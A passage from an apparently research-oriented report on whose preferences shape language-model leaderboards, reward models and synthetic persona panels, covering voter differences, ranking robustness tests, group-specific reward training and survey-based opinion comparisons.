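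Several differences between Arena and PRISM could explain this. Arena visitors ask many coding and practical questions, while PRISM steered people towards values and controversial topics. PRISM's participants were also more varied, and they were paid. PRISM told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which may have removed an advantage from models that write long, detailed answers.

The researchers tested whether features of the replies explained their scores. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher, and refusing to answer with a score about nine points lower. Together, the features they tested explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. When at least one model refused, participants chose one that hadn't 73% of the time. This is weaker evidence that participants avoided refusals than it sounds, because picking at random would give 75% if one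 of four models refused.

Because the people, prompts and instructions all differed, the comparison can't show that the voters caused the change in ranking. A better test would be to ask a sample of the public to judge prompts and replies taken from Chatbot Arena. If their ranking matched Chatbot Arena's, the original difference probably came from the prompts or the instructions.

Newer leaderboards have different voters, but not necessarily more typical ones. Scale AI's leaderboard collects votes from contributors who use its chat application. They are not paid to vote but get free access to expensive models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI contrasts them with the technology enthusiasts it expects on rival sites, but its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives their median age as 31 and reports that 88.6% have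 a degree. Only 7.4% are 55 or older, the age group with which Magistral Medium did much worse in HUMAINE.

Voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* follows 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, though the site identifies them by IP address, which several people may share. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Rankings from different months may therefore be comparable even when satisfaction scores aren't.

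### Differences that are only noise

Small amounts of data can make people look more different than they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 with one standard formula and 0.04 with another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

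The data can't support such a strong conclusion. These users averaged 59 queries across 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Even if all the users had identical preferences, chance would produce very different personal rankings. The same votes gave 0.43 with one formula and 0.04 with another, which suggests that the result also depends heavily on the formula. A simulation could estimate the effect of chance by giving every user the preferences implied by the overall ranking, generating as many votes as that user cast, and measuring how low the match falls. The real match would be evidence of different tastes only if it were well below the simulated one.

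Rankings based on large datasets can be fragile too. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes with the most influence on a ranking, removed them and recalculated it. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed the top model. Removing the same number at random would rarely matter. The result means the top two models were almost tied, so it would be unwise to choose between them on rank alone.

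### A procedure for testing a ranking

1. **Decide what has to be stable.** A buyer may only need to know whether one model beats another, or whether a model belongs in the top five. Either is easier to establish than the exact order of 20 models.
2. **Resample people, not votes.** Draw raters at random with replacement, keep all the votes of each rater drawn, and recalculate the ranking 1,000 times. If a model comes first in only 550 of these, treat the top place as undecided. Resampling single votes would make the ranking look too certain, because one person's votes resemble each other.
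3. **Compare real groups with random ones.** Shuffle the group labels among the raters, keeping each group the same size, and recalculate the rankings many times. If random groups often move a model by seven places, a seven-place move in a real group is weak evidence of a difference. With many groups and models, some large shifts will occur by chance, so compare the largest real shift with the largest one in each shuffle.
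4. **Hold the topic constant.** Weight each group to the same mix of topics or, better, have all the groups judge the same replies.
5. **Change the arbitrary choices.** Try another rule for ties, leave out the busiest raters, and remove a few influential votes as Huang and colleagues did. Adjust for style as well. When Scale AI adjusted for reply length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.
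6. **Repeat the test with new people.** Recruit a fresh sample from the target population, including any group that the first panel mostly missed. If the new test takes place months later, include some models that haven't changed, so that a shift in the raters' standards doesn't look like a change in the models.

A ranking that passes the second step but fails the third or sixth may be precise for the people who voted but wrong for others. In that case the researcher can publish a separate ranking, with margins of error, for each group that is large enough, and say which models' scores are too close to rank.

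## Checking whether a model trained on one group's feedback serves others

Raters' judgments help train models as well as compare finished ones on leaderboards. A chatbot trained on one group's preferences may not suit other groups, and hiring a few more raters from the same source won't show whether it does.

### InstructGPT's held-out raters

OpenAI ran two early tests of this kind on InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022). In one, described earlier, raters who had produced no training data still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the raters who had produced the training data.

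For the other test, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by the raters left out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models lost only about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. Most of what they had learned therefore wasn't specific to individual raters.

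This is good evidence about other raters from the same source, but not about another population. Suppose the vendors' workers like long answers more than the public does. All five groups will share that preference, so a reward model trained on four of them will pass when tested on the fifth. The test can show whether a model has learned the quirks of a few busy raters, but not whether it has learned a preference shared by the whole team. Ouyang and colleagues called their study of new raters an initial one and wrote that more work was needed on broader groups of users.

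### Separate models for separate groups

A more direct approach is to train the same model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. Ali and colleagues did this with ratings they collected in the United States and Germany. They trained one version on women's ratings and another on men's, using equal numbers of ratings, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black raters. They repeated each comparison on seven base models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' replies.

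The researchers summarise the differences between groups as 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. The table uses the slightly different figures from their detailed results and also includes two experiments in which they varied how they collected or combined ratings.

| Change in the training data | Quality scored | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
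| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| Every rating instead of the majority verdict | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices mattered more than who the raters were. They report that five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than two-point ones, and that keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than majority voting. These percentages are relative, which makes them look much larger than the differences between groups. In the same units, the handling of disagreement mattered more than twice as much as the raters' gender, but the rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender.

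The amount of training data may explain some of the technical effects. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 replies, so a version trained only on unanimous verdicts would have had about 260 replies to learn from. It reduced toxicity by 0.039, compared with 0.242 for the version that kept every rating. But a version trained on each reply's average rating reduced toxicity by 0.229, even though it also had only one label per reply. Much of the benefit of keeping disagreement therefore seems to come from recording how toxic people found a reply, which a majority verdict can hide.

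The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not which model each group would prefer. Black and conservative participants had given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps these participants approved of replies that other people found cold and GPT-4o-mini scored low. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but the researchers would have to ask Black users whether they find a low-scoring model cold.

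The size of the differences may also be specific to this study. All the prompts were about gender, and all the rated replies came from one small model without safety filters. An ordinary chatbot's more cautious replies might give men and women less to disagree about. Repeating the training on seven models makes it unlikely that the results depend on the peculiarities of one model, but all seven were trained on the same people's ratings. Another sample of women might have produced a larger difference, or none.

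### How one reward model blends its raters

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model, so each group's influence depends on how many of the comparisons it supplied. Suppose the health service's patients fall into two groups. People in one choose a long reply over a short one 90% of the time, and people in the other do so 10% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these score gaps:

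| Share of comparisons from people who like long replies | Comparisons that the long reply wins | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 |

If 70% of the raters come from the group that usually prefers long replies, the reward model predicts that a patient has a 66% chance of choosing the long reply, which isn't true of anyone in either group. If it always picks the long reply, it will be right 90% of the time for that group and 10% for the other. New raters recruited in the same proportions would again give an overall accuracy of 66%, so a test like OpenAI's would not reveal this difference. Weighting the raters, as in sortition-weighted training, changes how much each group counts but still produces one score for everybody.

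The next stage of training exaggerates the majority's preference. In the standard method, the finished chatbot's odds of giving the long reply are its original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.66 makes it give the long reply more than 99.8% of the time. The people who like short replies supplied 30% of the comparisons but would get a short reply about once in 760 answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty, the chatbot would always give the majority's preferred reply, however small the majority.

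### Recovering the groups from their comparisons

Kim and colleagues would instead have a model give each response in proportion to the number of people whose favourite it is. This is fairer to the minority in one sense, but fewer responses match what people want overall. Suppose 60% of patients always want a long reply, 40% always want a short one, and the chatbot can't tell which patients want which. If it always gives the long reply, 60% of patients always get what they want and the other 40% never do. If it gives the long reply 60% of the time and the short one 40% of the time, patients in the minority get what they want 40% of the time, but the share of all replies that match the patient's preference falls to 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

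To follow this rule, a developer needs to know how many people rank each response first. The comparisons show this directly when there are two responses, but Kim and colleagues prove that they don't when there are three or more, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if people are spread evenly over all six possible orders, even though nobody in the first population ranks B first and a third of the second does.

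The comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who like a given response best. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A over any rival, so their share of the population can't be larger than A's lowest share in any comparison. Here the limit is 50% for each of the three responses. Kim and colleagues' method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, so each gets a third. In the first population, half the people like A best, but the method would produce A only a third of the time, two-thirds as often as exact proportionality would require.

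No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than two-thirds of its proportional share when there are three responses, or more than a tenth when there are 20. The researchers' method did better than this worst case when they tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The worst-served group got about 49% of its proportional share on average, while the usual method gave at least one group nothing. However, people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one 60% of the time, compared with 78% under the usual method. The proofs also assume that everyone answers from a fixed ranking, but the inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that many people don't have one.

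Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, aim for the response with the highest average score across types of user, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. They prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which response that is either. Suppose the long reply wins 58% of comparisons. Everyone might lean slightly towards it, in which case its average score would be about 0.32 higher than the short reply's. Or 80% of people might choose it 72% of the time while the other 20% choose it only 1% of the time. It would still win 58% of comparisons, but the short reply's average score would be 0.16 higher.

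The average score may not be the right aim. The formula infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a careless rater appears to have weak preferences. Shirali and colleagues also criticise standard training for promoting mediocrity. In their example, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly favour medium ones. Direct preference optimisation, which trains without a separate reward model, would rank medium summaries first because they win just over half of their comparisons, even though long and short ones have higher average scores. But a developer who has to give everybody the same summary might reasonably choose a medium one, since no group likes it least.

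A developer who knows which comparisons came from the same person can estimate how much people differ and partly correct the training. A complete correction is possible if someone of every type judges every pair of responses, but it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. It works because the log-odds that a unanimous verdict favours one response over the other equal the sum of the raters' score gaps. If one rater has a 90% chance of choosing the long reply and another has a 30% chance, both choose it 27% of the time and both reject it 7% of the time. The natural logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, which is the sum of their two gaps.

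Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no direct training method of this kind can both reach the right answer and use the comparisons on which people disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources. Either way, the developer has to record who made each comparison, which is another reason to attach a pseudonymous identifier to every rating.

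### Candidate responses that are too alike

The result also depends on which responses the raters see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two responses are almost tied. Raising a third response from 2% to 4% of the candidates reverses the order in which direct preference optimisation ranks the first two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. The first response beats the third more easily than the second does, so showing the third more often helps the first.

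A more basic problem arises when all the responses are similar. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater has to choose by something else, such as tone or length. The dataset will then lack the preference that mattered most to that rater, however carefully the developer recruited the panel.

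The researchers focused on two ways in which values vary around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. People's preferences in their national surveys varied widely on both, but 21 language models answering the same everyday prompts in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and autonomy. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional response.

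To test whether this limits what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the PRISM data. The prompts stayed the same, but the candidate responses came from different sources:

- one Llama model, sampled repeatedly in the usual way
- the 21 models that PRISM had originally used
- one Llama model, told to write four responses that "represent diverse values".

A judge based on GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always preferred a given value, such as tradition, by choosing the response that best fitted that value. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models with four standard methods, then had the same judge compare each adapted model with the original.

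With ordinary candidates, the retrained models did little better than chance against the original, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With deliberately different candidates from a single model, they beat the original about 70–90% of the time. Instructing the model to make its candidates different had raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% on the everyday prompts. It also helped the models learn secular values, which they already favoured, because the judge now had contrasting responses to compare.

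The experiment used a simulated rater instead of people, and that rater was unusually single-minded. This makes the failure with ordinary candidates convincing, because models would probably have learned even less from real raters with mixed motives. It also makes the success with varied candidates less certain. The judge made mistakes too, agreeing with hand-labelled answers 86% of the time on tradition and 78% on autonomy.

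Zhang and colleagues used the new method for the Community Alignment dataset, in which raters began each conversation by choosing among three deliberately different responses and an ordinary one. Offering such varied responses makes it easier to learn what different people want, but changing the options can also change which response comes out best overall, as Shirali and colleagues' example shows. A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone should check that its preferred response still wins against the kinds of response the chatbot would normally produce.

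### Reward models tested across groups and languages

Some researchers have compared reward models with the opinions of groups that may have had no part in training them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used seven publicly available reward models to score the possible answers to 493 American opinion-survey questions, then converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. When the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

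This is some evidence that reward models share a bias towards particular groups, but weaker evidence about which groups. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score will produce nearly equal percentages, so it will seem close to any group whose opinions are evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Most of the seven models also date from 2023.

A model can do well on average but poorly for one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested language models as judges of chatbot safety, using the DICES ratings. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. This could be chance, since all three were compared with the same few Latinx raters, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with new Latinx raters before using any of the three.

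A test in another language doesn't necessarily measure the preferences of people who speak it. m-RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, covers 23 languages besides English, but its prompts and responses are translations (*CroCo*, 2026). A reward model that understands Hindi could score well on the Hindi version by predicting the choices of the people who judged the original responses. *mR3* (2025) reports that one multilingual reward model scored 89.0% on m-RewardBench but 68.4% on IndoPref, a test of Indonesian preferences. The two tests differ in too many ways for the gap to measure a difference between populations, but it shows that a high score on translated material doesn't guarantee a high score on a test of local preferences.

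*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a reward model tended to give the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This bias in how the model treats people could exist whoever supplied the ratings, so changing only the person described in a prompt does not show whether a model trained on one group's feedback serves others.

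### A test on a held-out population

Suppose the health service has trained a reward model on its platform workers' judgments and wants to know whether it works for patients over 75. It should recruit these patients from its own register, since older people on the platform may be unusually comfortable with computers. It also needs new platform workers who took no part in the training. Both groups should judge the same pairs of responses, including some pairs whose responses deliberately differ and some that answer questions older patients have asked.

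Testing the existing reward model on both groups isn't enough. If it predicts 70% of the new workers' choices but only 61% of the patients', the patients may want different things, or they may simply be less consistent. To find out which, the service should train a second reward model on other patients' ratings, with the same number of comparisons for each model. The results might look like this:

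| Reward model trained on | Accuracy for new platform workers | Accuracy for patients over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform workers | 70% | 61% |
| Patients over 75 | 63% | 69% |

Here the patients are nearly as predictable as the workers, but the first model has learned the wrong preferences for them. If the second model had also reached only 61% for patients, most of the gap would have come from inconsistency or from questions that are hard to judge. Asking some patients to judge a few pairs twice would help separate those explanations.

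If 300 patients each made 20 comparisons, and the correlation within each person's results were 0.1, the margin of error on the 61% would be about two percentage points. The choice of prompts adds uncertainty, so the service should resample both prompts and people when it calculates the margins. It should also decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and report the result separately for any group it is worried about, such as patients with poor eyesight.

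The last step is to train a chatbot with each reward model and have a new group of patients choose between the chatbots without knowing which is which. This step is needed because a reward model can predict patients' choices better without producing a chatbot they like noticeably more. If patients choose each chatbot about half the time, the original chatbot may be good enough for them. If they clearly prefer the one trained on patients' ratings, the service has evidence that its original panel was the wrong one for this purpose.

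A team without its own register can sometimes use public data. PRISM has too few people from most countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another preference dataset covering several countries, counts only one PRISM participant from Brazil. The PLURAL dataset has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has about 54,000 rows for India and 33,000 for Brazil, counting only prompts that raters wrote themselves, but all its raters could write in English.

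If a model fails the test, its developers may not need to start again. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 labelled examples from one group of PRISM participants to predict that group's preferences across the rest of the dataset, then trained a model on the predictions. In seven of eight set-ups, this model's responses were more similar to the ones the group had chosen than were the responses of a model trained on all the group's own data. Similarity is only a rough sign of what people would choose, so the health service would still need to test the new chatbot with patients who hadn't supplied any of the 500 examples.

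## Using language models in place of human raters

Finding patients over 75 to judge a chatbot takes time and money, so a developer might ask a language model to judge the replies instead. The developer can ask the model directly which of two replies is better. Anthropic replaced its human labels for harm with such judgments, and researchers often use them to score finished chatbots. Alternatively, the developer can give the model a persona, such as a 79-year-old retired bus driver with diabetes, and ask it to answer as that person might. A set of personas meant to represent a population is called a synthetic panel.

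Usually nobody chooses a target population for a model judge. Its judgments reflect what it learned from its training text and from the raters whose preferences its developer used, and developers rarely say who those raters were. If those raters preferred long replies, the judge may favour them too, and so may every model it helps to train.

Developers who use personas describe the target population as a list of attributes. They can match the census exactly on those attributes, and there is no non-response. But two patients with the same age, sex, job and illness become the same persona, so any other differences between them are lost unless the model invents them. A synthetic panel can therefore match the population's composition and still produce ratings with large errors within every group.

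### Cost, speed and reach

Language models are much cheaper to survey than people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, collected 95,200 survey answers from 14 models for $1.27, whereas PRISM paid its participants nearly £2 per conversation. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, note that synthetic respondents are also meant to provide answers within minutes and to stand in for people who are hard or expensive to reach. The claim about hard-to-reach people is the most attractive and the hardest to check, because a developer who can't recruit housebound patients, for example, has few real answers to compare with the synthetic ones.

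### Whose ratings a model judge resembles

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate texts from the POPQUORN dataset without giving them a particular persona. They compared the models' ratings with those of three people per text, for 1,500 texts rated for offensiveness and 3,717 rated for politeness. They then used a regression that adjusted for each rater and text to find which groups' ratings differed most from the models'.

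On the five-point offensiveness scale, both models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black raters' ratings than from White raters' ratings. On politeness, the gap was about 0.15 points. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, which would add up to roughly half a point between the ages of 20 and 70. On politeness, the models were furthest from people who hadn't finished high school, but only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from this group. The distance did not differ detectably between men and women.

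Demographics explained little of the overall distance between the models' ratings and the human raters', and the researchers found no single default persona. A model judge therefore can't be described as a stand-in for one group, such as young White men, although the two models tested were less accurate for older and Black raters. Newer models may differ, so a developer would have to repeat the test on its own judge.

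Schäfer and colleagues also put the raters' real demographic details into the prompts. This changed the offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o and 0.16 for Claude. Irrelevant details, such as a zodiac sign or a house number, sometimes changed the ratings more, though without a pattern. So when a persona changes a model's answers, developers shouldn't assume that the new answers are closer to those of the people the persona describes.

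### Synthetic employees in Lithuania

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested personas against a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work. In October 2026 they gave models profiles of 100 of these employees, each with 11 details such as age, education and sector, and asked for each person's answers. They compared 47 models that write their answers as text with 14 "decision models", which give a probability for each point on the answer scale.

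Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five comparisons. Half of it depends on how the answers to each question are distributed and which answers go together. The rest covers the consistency of one set of questions, the link between attitudes and performance, and differences between demographic groups.

Against all 263 employees, the best model scored 0.813. The 100 employees' own answers scored 0.886, but these employees had an advantage because they were part of the 263. The researchers therefore also scored everything against the 100 alone. In that comparison, a second sample of 100 employees averaged 0.79, and the best model scored 0.84. Eight of the text-writing models scored higher than the average human sample.

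This doesn't mean the models resembled the employees more closely than other employees did. Two of the five comparisons vary so much between small samples that the second group of people scored only 0.56 and 0.53 on them. On the distribution of answers, people scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90. With 100 respondents, the overall score is too noisy to distinguish the best models from people, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can replace human respondents.

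The models' answers were also bunched together. Real employees chose an end of the scale 27% of the time, while the typical text-writing model did so 3% of the time. Newer models were no better. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it never scored higher by that much.

The profiles may have contained too little information. When the researchers fitted a regression to data from 163 other employees, using a person's profile improved its predictions of that person's answers by only 1%.

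### Personas that determine too much

More detailed personas don't solve the problem. Suchecki and Florès built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including 21 statements about personal values, such as how much the person cared about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona, and the researchers compared their answers with the real respondent's.

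Among real people, the 31 attributes explained 19% of the variation in answers. In the synthetic answers, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. For example, the rule-following statement accounted for two-thirds of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about whether children should learn obedience, while real people who like rules disagree much more on that question.

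The synthetic answers correlated only weakly with those of the matching person, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression fitted to other people's answers, using the same attributes, reached 0.44. Asking the model again didn't reproduce the missing differences between people, because GPT-5-mini's repeated answers had only about 12% of the variation that remained among real people after accounting for the attributes.

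### Matching the average but not the variation

A model that gives the typical answer for each profile can roughly match the population's average while leaving out most of the disagreement. Suppose, as before, that 60% of patients always want a long reply and the rest always want a short one. A synthetic panel in which every persona chooses the long reply 60% of the time has the same average, but it would not show the health service that 40% of its patients will be dissatisfied every time.

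Even the average may be wrong. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of its personas, compared with 33% of the real people.

Developers can train a model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to each question. Jo (2026) did this with a small Llama model and American opinion surveys in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics.

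A language model can correctly predict what share of people give each answer to each question without showing which answers go together. Suppose half of patients prefer long replies to short ones, and half prefer a warm tone to a plain one. If these are the same people, a long, warm reply suits half the patients and a short, plain one suits the rest. If the two preferences are unrelated, each combination of length and tone suits only a quarter.

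Suchecki and Florès cite a study that measured this problem directly. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest synthetic one. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person, so another human sample would score 1.

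On two American surveys, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, meaning that the real people whom the models covered worst were 20–37% further from a synthetic respondent than such people normally are from another human. When the researchers adjusted the synthetic answers to match the human distribution on every question, the gap narrowed to 13–23%. Generating more synthetic respondents narrowed it only slowly. In a smaller test on one survey, three models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 with 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones.

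Simulating more personas makes a result look more precise than it is, because the usual margin of error doesn't include the model's own error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a more useful measure, the number of real respondents a model's answers effectively represent. This number varies by subject. Of the models tested, GPT-4o came closest to people's social opinions, but all of them poorly predicted how middle-school students answer mathematics questions.

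### Combining persona ratings with human ratings

A developer with a few human ratings can use them to correct a larger set of model predictions. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapt a statistical method called doubly robust estimation for this purpose. It starts with a model that predicts human ratings from persona ratings, the rater's characteristics and the text. The developer averages its predictions over the target population, then adds a correction based on how wrong they were for the human raters:

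estimate = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ + (1/n) × Σ wⱼ × (yⱼ − pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted rating for each of N cases from the target population. For each of n human raters, yⱼ is the actual rating, pⱼ is the predicted one, and wⱼ is a weight that corrects for the panel's skew, as in post-stratification. The weights can also allow for raters who drop out.

Suppose the panel from the earlier age example has only 100 people, A is a long reply and B a short one, and the personas' own answers serve as the predictions:

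| Age group | Share of population | Human raters | Weight | Predicted to prefer long | Actually prefer long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 80 | 0.625 | 70% | 60% |
| 45 and over | 50% | 20 | 2.5 | 55% | 35% |

The personas alone give 62.5% support for the long reply, and the unweighted panel gives 55%. The personas' predictions were 10 points too high for younger people and 20 points too high for older people. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average correction of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−20), or −15 points. The corrected estimate is 62.5 − 15, or 47.5%, which is right if the raters are typical of their age groups.

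The method is called doubly robust because accurate weights can make up for wrong predictions, and accurate predictions can make up for wrong weights. In this example the weights were right and the predictions were wrong. If the predictions had been right, at 60% and 35%, there would have been no errors to correct, and the estimate would have been 47.5% even with bad weights. If both are wrong, the method can fail. With the original predictions and equal weights, the correction is only −12 points and the estimate is 50.5%, which wrongly shows a majority preferring the long reply.

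In practice, neither the predictions nor the weights are perfect. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the method's margins of error are still valid in large samples if the product of their errors shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, so a moderately good model for each can be enough.

Weighting the 100 human raters alone would also have given 47.5%. The personas give some protection against bad weights, and they can narrow the margin of error if they predict differences within each group, though perhaps not by much. On real safety ratings from DICES, the correlation between persona and human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. In the simplest case, a correlation of 0.43 removes 0.43², or 18%, of the variance, which is like recruiting about 23% more people. A correlation of 0.23 is like recruiting only about 6% more.

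As with post-stratification, the estimate can also be wrong if the raters judge differently from other people with the same recorded characteristics, or if a group has no human raters.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on samples skewed to different degrees, checking how often its 95% intervals contained the true average. With conversations from DICES, the intervals contained it 86% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. With conversations from PRISM, the figures were 93% and 66%. Intervals based only on personas never contained the true average in either test. However, GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings for the PRISM test, and most of the persona ratings were existing ratings with errors added. The researchers also created the skew themselves, so the tests provide little evidence about panels whose members differ from other people in unrecorded ways.

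### When a synthetic panel is defensible

The case for using a model is strongest when it extends the designers' own judgment, in Coyne's sense. If the health service has a written rule about when to recommend an ambulance, a model can apply it to thousands of replies, and staff can check a sample against their own answers. This task doesn't depend on any population's opinion. A synthetic panel can't have authority, because nobody has been consulted, and on its own it is poor evidence of what a community thinks.

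Using a language model can still help a researcher prepare to ask real people. Suchecki and Florès consider synthetic respondents suitable for testing the wording of questions, comparing broad groups and suggesting hypotheses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė are more cautious and say that decision models do not replace a pilot study or a pretest. A sensible compromise is to use personas to find obvious faults in a questionnaire, then run the pilot with people.

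If the health service wants to use personas for more than preparation, it should ask 300 randomly chosen patients over 75 to judge a sample of the same replies. It can divide these patients at random into two groups of 150 and draw 150 personas. If the two groups' judgments are much closer to each other than the personas' judgments are to the patients', the personas are not an adequate substitute. The comparison should cover the averages, the spread of answers and which answers tend to occur together. The service should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, and repeat the check whenever the model changes.

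A synthetic panel that fails may still provide useful predictions for the doubly robust method, which would correct them using the 300 patients' judgments. If the service can't recruit any such patients, it can't tell whether the personas resemble them. It should then report the result as a model's prediction instead of as patients' judgments.

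## Comparing a finished model with population surveys

Companies rarely disclose who rated their models' responses, so some researchers try to infer this from the finished model. They give it questions from an opinion survey and look for the group of people whose answers are closest to the model's. This saves the cost of a new survey, because a polling organisation has already collected the people's answers. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers ask the questions, and a model's answers can resemble those of a group that had nothing to do with its training.

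### Scoring one question

Suppose the health service has asked patients how much they trust chatbots with health questions, and now puts the same question to a language model, with the options labelled A, B and C. The model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researcher can read off the probabilities of the three letters. If these are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06, dividing each by their total of 0.60 gives 50%, 40% and 10%.

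| | A lot | Some | Not at all | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Younger patients | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.875 |
| Older patients | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.50 |

The similarity score comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To match the younger patients, 10% of the model's answers have to move two places, from "a lot" to "not at all", and 5% have to move one place. The distance is 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.25. Then:

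similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

This gives a similarity of 1 − 0.25/2, or 0.875. For the older patients, the distance is 0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × 1, or 1, and the similarity is 0.50. The researcher averages the scores over many questions, and an average of 1 would mean identical answers throughout.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this score with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. The study compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Models without feedback training came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberals, graduates and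 people with high incomes.

OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.77 for similarity to both liberals and very conservative people. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. The researchers describe this as a shift towards liberals, but the score was lower for both groups, with a smaller drop for liberals. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas members of any real group disagree.

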